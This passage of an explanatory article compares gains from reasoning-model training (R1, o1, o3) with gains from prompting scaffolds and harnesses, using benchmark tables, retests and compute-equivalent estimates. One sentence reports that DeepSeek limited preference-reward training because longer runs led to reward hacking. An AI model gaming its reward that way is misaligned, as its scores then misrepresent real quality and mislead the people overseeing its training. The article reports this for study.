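| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 59.1 | 75.8 | +16.7 |
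| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 36.2 | 50.0 | +13.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 42.0 | 43.2 | +1.2 |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 88.5 | 88.8 | +0.3 |
| DROP | Reasoning about a passage | 91.6 | 89.1 | −2.5 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions about format | 86.1 | 46.6 | −39.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Open-ended answers, graded by a model | 70.0 | 24.7 | −45.3 |

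The two large drops mostly reflect the fact that DeepSeek trained its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to follow instructions and answer helpfully, but did not train R1-Zero to do so. Reinforcement learning itself also seems to have done some harm, since the base model scored 58.6 on IF-Eval, 12 points more than R1-Zero.

R1's last training stage suggests that the gains depend on what the reward measures. In that stage, DeepSeek added rewards from models it had trained to predict which answers people prefer. R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests open-ended answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The preference rewards were less reliable, and DeepSeek used them for just 400 steps because longer training led to reward hacking.

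The gain on SWE-bench Verified was small because DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on tasks that involve repairing real software. Checking each repair takes a long time, which slows down training. The result is therefore weak evidence of what more training on such tasks would achieve.

OpenAI found a similar division when it asked people to compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. The raters preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. Someone who tested the new training method only on those language tasks would have missed most of its effect.

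The early gains did not extend equally to every kind of reasoning problem, and the first reasoning models did not always do well even on puzzles. When ARC Prize tested o1-preview and o1-mini on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, it described their scores as modest. Later models have scored higher, so this result is evidence only about the early models.

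### How many of the gains survive a retest?

After R1 appeared, many groups applied reinforcement learning to small open models and reported improvements. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested these models under common conditions and found that many of the improvements disappeared.

The tests were too small and the methods too inconsistent to measure gains reliably. On a 30-problem AIME test, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in sampling. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 points. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, shifted scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers shifted them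 by up to 8. A group that ran each model once could easily have reported a ten-point gain that was due only to chance.

For the retest, Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on each AIME contest and chose the best settings for each model. Several of the models started from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's solutions. That starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. Three models from the Open-RS project, which had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from further reinforcement learning, scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, none a statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the exception, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, where its starting model scored 22.3%.

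Reinforcement learning did better when it started from base models. The table shows two examples, with the instruction-tuned version of each base model for comparison. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Same base after reinforcement learning (Oat-Zero) | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
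| Same base after instruction tuning | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Same base after reinforcement learning (Open Reasoner Zero) | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |
| Same base after instruction tuning | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |

Oat-Zero's gain of 15 points on MATH500 is well outside the noise, but ordinary instruction tuning gained more, and Oat-Zero did not improve on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of overfitting, meaning that developers had tuned their methods to the older tests. Open Reasoner Zero improved on both contests and beat the instruction-tuned model on five of the six benchmarks in the study.

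Supervised fine-tuning on long solutions gave more dependable results. OpenThinker-7B scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, while the instruction-tuned model it started from scored 7.3%. But OpenThinker was trained on R1's solutions, so its result also depends on the reinforcement learning used to train R1. The same is true of R1-Distill, which had already learned much of what R1 had learned when further training failed to improve it.

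DeepSeek also found that small models gain more from imitation than from reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 72.6% after being trained to imitate R1's solutions, with no reinforcement learning of its own. Early in the project, DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their solutions grew longer.

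The retest is therefore good evidence against many claims about small models, but it does not undermine the results for o1 and R1-Zero. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per AIME problem, which removes most of the luck in sampling, but the choice of problems is still a source of error. If we treat the 30 problems as a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error is about 7 points for the base model's score, 8 for R1-Zero's, and 10 for the difference between them. The error in the difference is smaller if we account for both models facing the same problems. R1-Zero's gain of 62 points is about six times the 10-point error, and o1's lead of 65 points over GPT-4o is at least as secure.

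Larger tests gave similar results. Guo and colleagues collected 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them in one attempt, and GPT-4o solved 24.7%. A lucky set of 30 problems cannot explain that difference, but the models come from different companies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

### Why later scores are harder to explain

By late 2026, newer reasoning models scored higher than o1 and R1 in competition mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for part of the improvement, but developers can also raise these scores by changing the base model, the training data, the tools or the computation allowed per answer. The experiments around o1 and R1 give some idea of how large those other effects can be.

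The same kind of training works better on a better base model. After long runs of reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 77.9%. The training runs were not identical, but much of that 31-point difference probably comes from the base models. If a developer improves both pretraining and reinforcement learning before releasing a new model, we can't tell from the final score how much each contributed.

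Training data causes a similar problem. A base model whose pretraining text includes long solutions by earlier reasoning models may already have behaviors that R1-Zero developed during reinforcement learning. Its measured gain from reinforcement learning could then be smaller, even if the finished model is better. Developers can also fine-tune a model on such solutions directly, as DeepSeek did with the 32-billion-parameter model that reached 72.6%.

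R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. When a later model runs code while solving a problem, its score measures the model and its tools together. Testing the model with the same tools before reinforcement learning would show how much of the improvement comes from the tools alone.

The number of attempts can matter as much as training. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, which a selection program chose. Choosing them at random would have scored about 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection program, the same model scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

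Even with one attempt per problem, models can generate very different amounts of text. On the 366 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's whole answers averaged 711. To attribute a new score to reinforcement learning, a developer would have to test the same model before and after that training, with the same tools and a stated limit on tokens and attempts.

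## What happens when scaffolds and reasoning models are tried on the same problems?

An evaluator can separate the effect of a scaffold from the effect of training by testing a chat model and a reasoning model on the same problems, each with and without the scaffold. OpenAI's first results for o1 include all four scores for the 2024 AIME, if we count a majority vote over 64 samples as the scaffold.

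| | One attempt | Vote over 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat model) | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview (reasoning model) | 44.6% | 56.7% |

Voting added 4.1 points to GPT-4o's score, while o1-preview scored 35.3 points more than GPT-4o in one attempt. The gain from voting was equal to about 12% of that gap. Voting also added 12.1 points to o1-preview's score, so the scaffold still helped after training. That was three times GPT-4o's gain in points, but the odds of a correct answer rose by a similar factor for both models, about 1.5 for GPT-4o and 1.6 for o1-preview.

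Few experiments test both chat models and reasoning models, each with and without a scaffold. In late 2024, researchers mostly compared a scaffolded chat model with a reasoning model that had little or no scaffold, which is also the comparison our evaluator needs.

### GPT-4o in a scaffold and o1 without one

*A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o in several scaffolds with o1-preview and o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The study used 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, 139 problems from the easiest division of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), 274 HotpotQA questions, and 226 tasks from Collie, which asks for text that obeys strict rules, such as a paragraph of exactly three sentences without the word "of".

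The scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues kept only hard items on three of the four tests. For example, they removed every HotpotQA and Collie item that more than two of four other chat models got right.

They tried four kinds of scaffold.

- In best-of-N, GPT-4o wrote N answers and then, acting as judge, chose one of them.
- In stepwise best-of-N, GPT-4o split the problem into smaller ones and chose the best of N answers at each step.
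- In Self-Refine, GPT-4o criticised and revised its own answer.
- In the agent workflow, GPT-4o worked through a planned series of subtasks, with prompts written for that kind of problem.

| System | AIME | USACO | HotpotQA | Collie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 12.2% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 43.4% |
| Best of 4 | 12.2% | 5.0% | 13.5% | 39.8% |
| Best of 8 | 13.3% | 7.9% | 16.4% | 38.5% |
| Stepwise, one answer per step | 5.6% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
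| Stepwise, best of 4 | 7.8% | 0.0% | 15.7% | 19.6% |
| Self-Refine | 9.2% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Agent workflow | 15.6% | 22.2% | 15.0% | 46.1% |
| o1-preview alone | 44.0% | 44.6% | 14.6% | 34.1% |
| o1-mini alone | 62.0% | 12.2% | 15.3% | 53.5% |

On AIME, GPT-4o solved 11 of the 90 problems (12%) alone, 12 (13%) with best-of-8 and 14 (16%) with the agent workflow. The workflow's gain of three problems could easily be luck, but o1-preview solved 44.0% and o1-mini 62.0%, leads too large to be luck.

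The agent workflow did much better on USACO, where it raised GPT-4o's score from 5.0% to 22.2%. That is half of o1-preview's score and well above o1-mini's 12.2%. An evaluator who compared the workflow only with o1-mini on USACO would have concluded that scaffolding helped more than training to reason, even though o1-mini was the best system on AIME.

Several scaffolds beat o1-preview on the two language tests, but these results are weak evidence that scaffolding can replace training. On HotpotQA, best-of-8 answered 45 of the 274 questions correctly and o1-preview answered 40, a difference that could be due to chance. On Collie, GPT-4o scored 9 points higher than o1-preview without any scaffold. Best-of-N lowered GPT-4o's score, and the workflow raised it by less than 3 points.

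### How far the comparison can be trusted

Wu and colleagues ran best-of-N with at most eight samples on most tests. On HotpotQA they tried up to 16 and found that accuracy levelled off or fell after eight. More samples would probably not have changed the AIME result much either, because OpenAI's vote over 64 samples raised GPT-4o's score on the 2024 contest by only 4 points.

The judge was a more serious limit. When a person instead of GPT-4o chose among four answers on HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 33%, more than twice o1-preview's score. So GPT-4o had often written a correct answer and then failed to choose it. When either of two specialised reward models was the judge, accuracy stayed below 15%. On Collie, human judges did only slightly better than the automatic ones, so selection was not the main problem there.

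The results for Self-Refine are hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues write that it improved slightly on GPT-4 in most tasks, but their table shows a tiny improvement on HotpotQA and losses on the other three tests. It scored zero on Collie, where GPT-4o alone passed 43% of the tasks. Wu and colleagues suspect that repeated revisions drifted from the required format. If so, the zero is weak evidence about whether GPT-4o can find mistakes in its reasoning.

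Some of the percentages also don't correspond to a whole number of problems. The workflow's 22.22% on USACO would be 30.9 of the stated 139 problems, and o1-preview's 44.00% on AIME would be 39.6 of the stated 90. These scores may be averages over several runs, or they may come from a subset of the problems, in which case the systems did not all face the same test.

OpenAI has not named o1's base model, so the gap between o1 and GPT-4o may come partly from better pretraining, which a scaffold could not be expected to make up for.

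### Medical exams

A scaffold came much closer to o1-preview on medical exams. In 2023, Microsoft researchers built Medprompt, a three-step scaffold for multiple-choice questions, and tested it with GPT-4.

1. A search program finds practice questions similar to the test question.
2. The scaffold puts them in the prompt, each with a step-by-step explanation that GPT-4 wrote earlier. The researchers had discarded explanations that led to a wrong answer.
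3. The model answers the test question several times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and the scaffold takes a majority vote.

Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* gives GPT-4's scores on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, as prompting techniques were added. GPT-4 scored 81.7% without examples and 83.9% with randomly chosen ones. Adding explanations to the examples raised the score to 87.3%, choosing examples similar to the question raised it to 88.4%, and voting among several answers raised it to 90.2%.

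A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) compared these results with o1-preview's. The last column of the table gives Medprompt's gain as a share of o1-preview's, both measured from the five-example score.

| Test | GPT-4 Turbo, five examples | GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | o1-preview | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81.4% | 90.2% | 96.0% | 60% |
| MedMCQA | 72.4% | 79.1% | 83.9% | 58% |
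| JMLE-2024 | 87.3% | 92.7% | 98.2% | 50% |
| MMLU Clinical Knowledge | 86.4% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 131% |
| MMLU College Medicine | 76.9% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 91% |
| MMLU Medical Genetics | 92.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 86% |
| MMLU College Biology | 95.1% | 97.9% | 98.6% | 80% |
| MMLU Anatomy | 80.0% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 72% |
| MMLU Professional Medicine | 93.8% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 44% |

Medprompt recovered at least 44% of o1-preview's gain on every test, and on Clinical Knowledge it beat o1-preview by 2.2 points. However, the shares at the top of the scale are sensitive to small differences in score. On Professional Medicine, o1-preview gained only 3.2 points, and GPT-4o scored 97.4% without any examples, slightly more than o1-preview.

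Nori and colleagues built the JMLE-2024 test from 275 questions in Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, after the end of o1-preview's training data. So o1-preview could not have memorised the answers, and it still beat Medprompt by 5.5 points.

The 96.0% for o1-preview on MedQA probably comes from a vote over several runs. Microsoft labels the o1-preview results in one of its charts as an ensemble, which means such a vote. Elsewhere it reports a baseline of 94.9% and an improvement of 1.1 points from voting over 15 runs, which add up to 96.0%. Compared with the 94.9% baseline instead, Medprompt recovered 65% of the gain.

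On the MedQA questions, a single run of o1-preview cost less than the Medprompt scaffold with GPT-4 Turbo and was more accurate. Medprompt with the newer, cheaper GPT-4o scored about 92% for roughly $50, while a vote over five runs of o1-preview scored about 96% for roughly $500.

### Why the recovered share varied so much

For the three main comparisons, the best scaffold recovered very different shares of o1-preview's gain.

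| Test | Start | Best scaffold | o1-preview | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 12.2% | 15.6% | 44.0% | 11% |
| USACO | 5.0% | 22.2% | 44.6% | 43% |
| MedQA | 81.4% | 90.2% | 96.0% | 60% |

Suppose our evaluator had used the MedQA share of 0.60 to predict o1-preview's AIME score. The workflow added 3.3 points to GPT-4o's 12.2%, and dividing those points by 0.60 gives a predicted gain of 5.6 points and a score of about 18%. The USACO share gives a predicted score of about 20%. o1-preview actually scored 44%. Applying the AIME share to MedQA gives a predicted score above 100%.

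Part of the variation comes from different starting points. The MedQA comparison starts from a model shown example questions with answers but no reasoning, so Medprompt's gain includes the benefit of writing out the reasoning. GPT-4o's starting score on AIME probably included most of that benefit. If we start the MedQA comparison at 87.3%, the score with worked explanations but without similar examples or voting, Medprompt's share of the gain to 94.9% falls from 65% to 38%.

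The scaffolds also differed from test to test. Wu and colleagues used two custom versions of ChatGPT from OpenAI's catalogue, "math solver" for AIME and "code copilot" for USACO. The gap between 11% and 43% could reflect the quality of these assistants as much as any difference between mathematics and programming. Best-of-8, which used the same method on both tests, recovered 3% of the gain on AIME and 7% on USACO.

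The remaining difference probably comes from the kinds of problems. A medical question has a few fixed answer choices, and much of the difficulty is recalling the right facts, which similar practice questions can help with. An AIME problem needs a long solution, and if all eight of GPT-4o's attempts contain an error, no judge can pick a correct one. Nori and colleagues saw a related pattern in the Japanese exam, where o1-preview's lead was larger on long questions describing a patient's case than on short ones.

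The share also falls as developers train their reasoning models further. On AIME 2024, the vote over 64 samples recovered 12% of o1-preview's gain but only 6% of the full o1's.

### Putting a reasoning model in a scaffold

Some scaffolds that help a chat model do nothing for a reasoning model, or make it worse. Nori and colleagues tested the parts of Medprompt separately on o1-preview. Five random examples, which had raised GPT-4's MedQA score by 2.2 points, lowered o1-preview's by 1.4, and examples similar to the test question lowered it by 2.2. Random examples did raise o1-preview's score on the Japanese exam by 1.2 points. But averaged over the medical tests, similar examples lowered its score from 94.2% to 93.7%.

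Voting over 15 runs still raised o1-preview's average, from 94.2% to 95.5%, and improved its score on every group of tests. A likely explanation is that worked examples mainly show a model how to reason through a question, which o1-preview already does, while voting removes random errors that remain after training.

Experiments with open reasoning models gave a similar result. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using extra computation on the AIME contests of 2022 to 2024. The first was to draw several separate solutions. The second was to remove the model's final answer, add "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let the model continue for up to 40 further steps.

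The forced revisions steadily lowered the accuracy of QwQ, an open reasoning model, and of the smallest model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. Larger models trained the same way improved at first and then fluctuated. The revisions corrected no more than 10% of wrong answers in any model. The 32-billion-parameter model kept its original answer 72% of the time when that answer was wrong. For QwQ and the R1 models, generating separate solutions gave better coverage than revision.

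The reasoning models had already revised their work, often several times, before Zeng and colleagues made them continue. The experiment therefore measures the value of further revision after a model would normally have stopped, and does not show that self-correction is useless to reasoning models.

### From hand-built strategies to o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a case in which further training did better than an elaborate scaffold. The scaffolded model was o1-ioi, OpenAI's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which used a strategy that OpenAI's engineers designed for that contest.

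1. The scaffold split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model also wrote programs that produced random test inputs, and others that checked whether those inputs were valid.
3. The scaffold ran the candidate programs on the test inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs.
4. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and the programs' results on the public tests and the generated ones.
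5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

OpenAI also tested the model and parts of this strategy on simulated Codeforces contests.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, without programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2,214 |
| o3, early version | 2,724 |

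The full strategy added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, 285 of them from discarding programs that failed the public tests. A scaffold can do this only where such tests exist. HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 software projects, has no public tests, but o1-preview's single-attempt score on it was about 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's.

An early version of o3, which OpenAI had trained with more reinforcement learning, was rated 510 points higher than o1-ioi with its full strategy. The strategy closed 44% of the gap between o1-ioi without it and o3. That is similar to the share for USACO, but it's measured in rating points and starts from a model that could already reason.

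The results from the Olympiad show the same order. o1-ioi scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. A later version of o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems with the same limit, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI still used a scaffold for o3, but a much simpler one than for o1-ioi. It drew 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation, without splitting the problems into subtasks or grouping the programs.

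During training, o3 learned to do part of what engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program, ran both on small random inputs, and compared their outputs. An evaluator who watched o1-ioi's scaffold in 2024 would have seen a rough version of a method that the next model used without instructions, but would have underestimated how well it would work, because o3 was also better at writing the programs.

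OpenAI concludes that o3 no longer needed the hand-built strategy. However, OpenAI did not report results for o3 with that strategy, so its results don't show whether the strategy would have raised the score further. Later work suggests that similar scaffolds still help. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad by combining the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b with a scaffold that, like OpenAI's, groups programs by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from them in turn.

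*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes how its developers trained two models with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then ran both in a loop that refined their solutions during the contest. So in 2026 developers were still adding scaffolds to models trained specifically for competitive programming.

### ARC-AGI, where a scaffold beat o1-preview

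Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that links the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle that tried to express the rule. His scaffold ran every program on the example pairs to see which ones reproduced them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that this search scored 43%. The table compares that score with other results on ARC Prize's unpublished semi-private tasks.

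| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 5% |
| Program search from 2020 (icecuber) | 17% |
| o1-preview alone | 18% |
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's search | 43% |
| o3 preview, 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |

Greenblatt's search added 38 points to GPT-4o's score, while o1-preview scored 13 points higher than GPT-4o. The scaffold's gain was therefore 292% of the reasoning model's. On the public tasks, where ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives Greenblatt's score as 42%, the figure is about 270%.

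The puzzles suit this kind of search because the example pairs act as an automatic check, so the scaffold can reject most wrong programs without relying on GPT-4o's judgement. Ordinary computation can also solve many of them, as the 2020 entry shows, and ARC Prize estimates that brute-force search without AI could solve at least half of ARC-AGI. When ARC Prize tested o1-preview, the model had no automatic check and did not generate thousands of programs, so the scaffold had a large advantage in computation.

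At that point, an evaluator could have taken 43% as a generous upper limit on what training GPT-4o to reason would achieve. The o1-preview score was below that limit, but three months later a preview of o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per task, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Greenblatt's search had achieved only 54% of o3's gain over GPT-4o.

OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. The preview gained 12 points when OpenAI raised the number of samples from 6 to 1,024, so part of its score came from extra attempts.

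### Scaffolds on later ARC-AGI tests

Scaffolds still improved ARC-AGI scores a great deal after reasoning models had replaced GPT-4o. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for a harder set of puzzles in the same format. The system generates up to 29 candidate solutions per task, some by reasoning in text, some from images of the grids and some by writing code. A judge model then reviews all the candidates' reasoning in three separate calls, and picks the two most likely answers in each.

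The system scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks, at about $39 per task. The best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%, so the scaffold cut the error rate by 41%. The scaffold combined models from different companies, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so some of the improvement may come from the models making different mistakes.

Land designed the judges to catch cases where the most common answer is wrong. On the public tasks, using the judges solved seven more test cases than taking a majority vote over the same candidates, and the judges accounted for 13% of the system's total cost. Repeated refinement made the results worse because the candidates became more alike. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed, but ARC Prize ran the semi-private test itself.

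On ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test, changing what the model could remember mattered more than any search. The test consists of small games without instructions, and a system scores well by finishing them in few actions compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for Astra in two scaffolds, called harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

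| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. At maximum effort, the whole test cost about $17,300 in the Provider Adapter and $26,100 in the Standard harness.

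Two months earlier, OpenAI had found the same kind of effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

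These harnesses control how much of its earlier work the model can see. Unlike the scaffolds of 2022 to 2024, they don't propose ideas, draw extra answers or choose among them. In a game that takes hundreds of moves, some program has to control what the model sees, so no score measures the model entirely on its own. A fair comparison between two models has to name the harness and use the same one for both.

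Many reports of Astra's result compared models run in different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol used the Provider Adapter for Astra and the Standard harness for Sol. With both models in the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

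## How do the two gains compare when converted into training compute?

Medprompt added about 9 points on MedQA, and o1-preview scored 35 points more than GPT-4o on AIME. Points on different tests don't measure the same thing, so researchers sometimes compare techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much pretraining compute a model would need to get the same improvement without the technique.

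### From a score to an amount of compute

Researchers can convert a gain into training compute because, within a family of similar models, those with more pretraining compute usually score higher.

1. Collect the scores and pretraining compute of several models from one family, all without the technique.
2. Fit a curve to them. Scores can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) is a natural choice.
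3. Measure the score of one model with the technique added.
4. Find the point on the curve where a model without the technique would reach that score, and read off its compute.
5. Divide that compute by the amount the model actually used.

Suppose that in a family of models, every tenfold increase in training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), triples the odds of a correct answer.

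| Pretraining compute | Odds of a correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 0.25 | 20% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.75 | 43% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.25 | 69% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.75 | 87% |

A scaffold raises the score of the 10²⁴ model from 43% to 60%, which doubles its odds from 0.75 to 1.5. Ten times the compute triples the odds, so doubling them takes 10^(log 2 / log 3), or about 4.3, times the compute. This multiple is the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain.

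A researcher with too few models to fit a curve can still find a lower bound on the gain. If a small model with the technique beats a larger one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's.

### What the earlier methods were worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues mostly used such bounds in their 2023 survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They ran no experiments, relying instead on published results for prompting, scaffolds, tool use and fine-tuning. Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. The table gives the results for prompting, scaffolding and selection. The last column shows how much each method increased inference compute, the computation used to produce an answer.

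| Method | Comparison behind the estimate | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with examples beat the 175-billion one without, on SuperGLUE | more than 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | 62-billion-parameter PaLM with it beat the 540-billion one without, on GSM8K | about 9 | up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that combines tree search and reflection | GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 without it, on HumanEval | more than 10 | about 80 times |
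| Trained verifier that picks one of 100 solutions | 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with it beat the 175-billion one without, on GSM8K | more than 26 | 200 times |
| Verifier trained on each step, not just on final answers | Gain of 8 points, where 200 times the pretraining compute gave 20 | about 8 | no increase |

The chain-of-thought estimate is the ratio of two PaLM model sizes, 540 billion and 62 billion parameters, which is about 9. Google trained all its PaLM models on the same amount of text, so their compute was proportional to their size. The last row assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, which gives 200^(8/20), or about 8. The LATS estimate is less certain because it relies on outsiders' guesses about how much compute OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

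Davidson and colleagues lacked the data to calculate a gain for Tree of Thoughts, although they estimated that it uses more than 100 times the inference compute of a single chain of thought. They also estimated a gain of about 6 for the techniques behind AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, and classed it as a result of better selection. But in the results they reproduce, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Adding the selection step, which groups programs by behaviour, changed the share of problems solved from 12.4% to 12.2%. Drawing more samples helped far more. A 300-million-parameter version with a million samples per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand, which implies a gain of more than 100 for a thousand times as many samples.

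The estimated gain from the same technique can vary widely. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with newer models from Anthropic, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2.0 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the result was meaningless. Most of these tests involved less mathematics than GSM8K. Google had also trained its largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful and chain of thought more valuable.

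### What reasoning training was worth

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI applied the method to reasoning models in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a sigmoid to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much training compute a GPT model would need to match o1-high, which is o1 at its highest reasoning setting. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute.

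Ho and Berg repeated this for two mathematics tests and several other pairs of models. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. They think reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to the compute used for these models, which is very little for such an improvement.

The pairs are partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, for example, in which case comparing o3 with GPT-4o would overstate the gain from reasoning training by including other improvements. Another error probably makes the estimated gain too small. Developers improved their pretraining methods between models, so the fitted curve makes extra compute look more effective than it was.

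For a second model family, Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". They assumed that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. About half of the gain appeared with extended thinking off, and the other half when it was turned on. Compute-equivalent gains multiply in this calculation, so a tenfold gain splits into two equal factors of about 3.2.

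### Is a tenfold gain the same in both cases?

When converted into training compute, the estimated gain from reasoning training is similar to those from chain of thought, LATS and the trained verifier. These estimates are evidence against the usual account that prompting brought small gains and reinforcement learning a sudden leap. Ho and Berg also consider the gain from reasoning training comparable to those from many earlier techniques applied after pretraining, though they think it may differ mainly in how many kinds of tasks it improves.

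But the estimates come from different tests and different starting points. The chain-of-thought gain is measured against a PaLM model that gave only an answer. o1's ninefold gain is over GPT-4o, which usually wrote out its working already, so it comes on top of much of the benefit that the survey credits to chain of thought.

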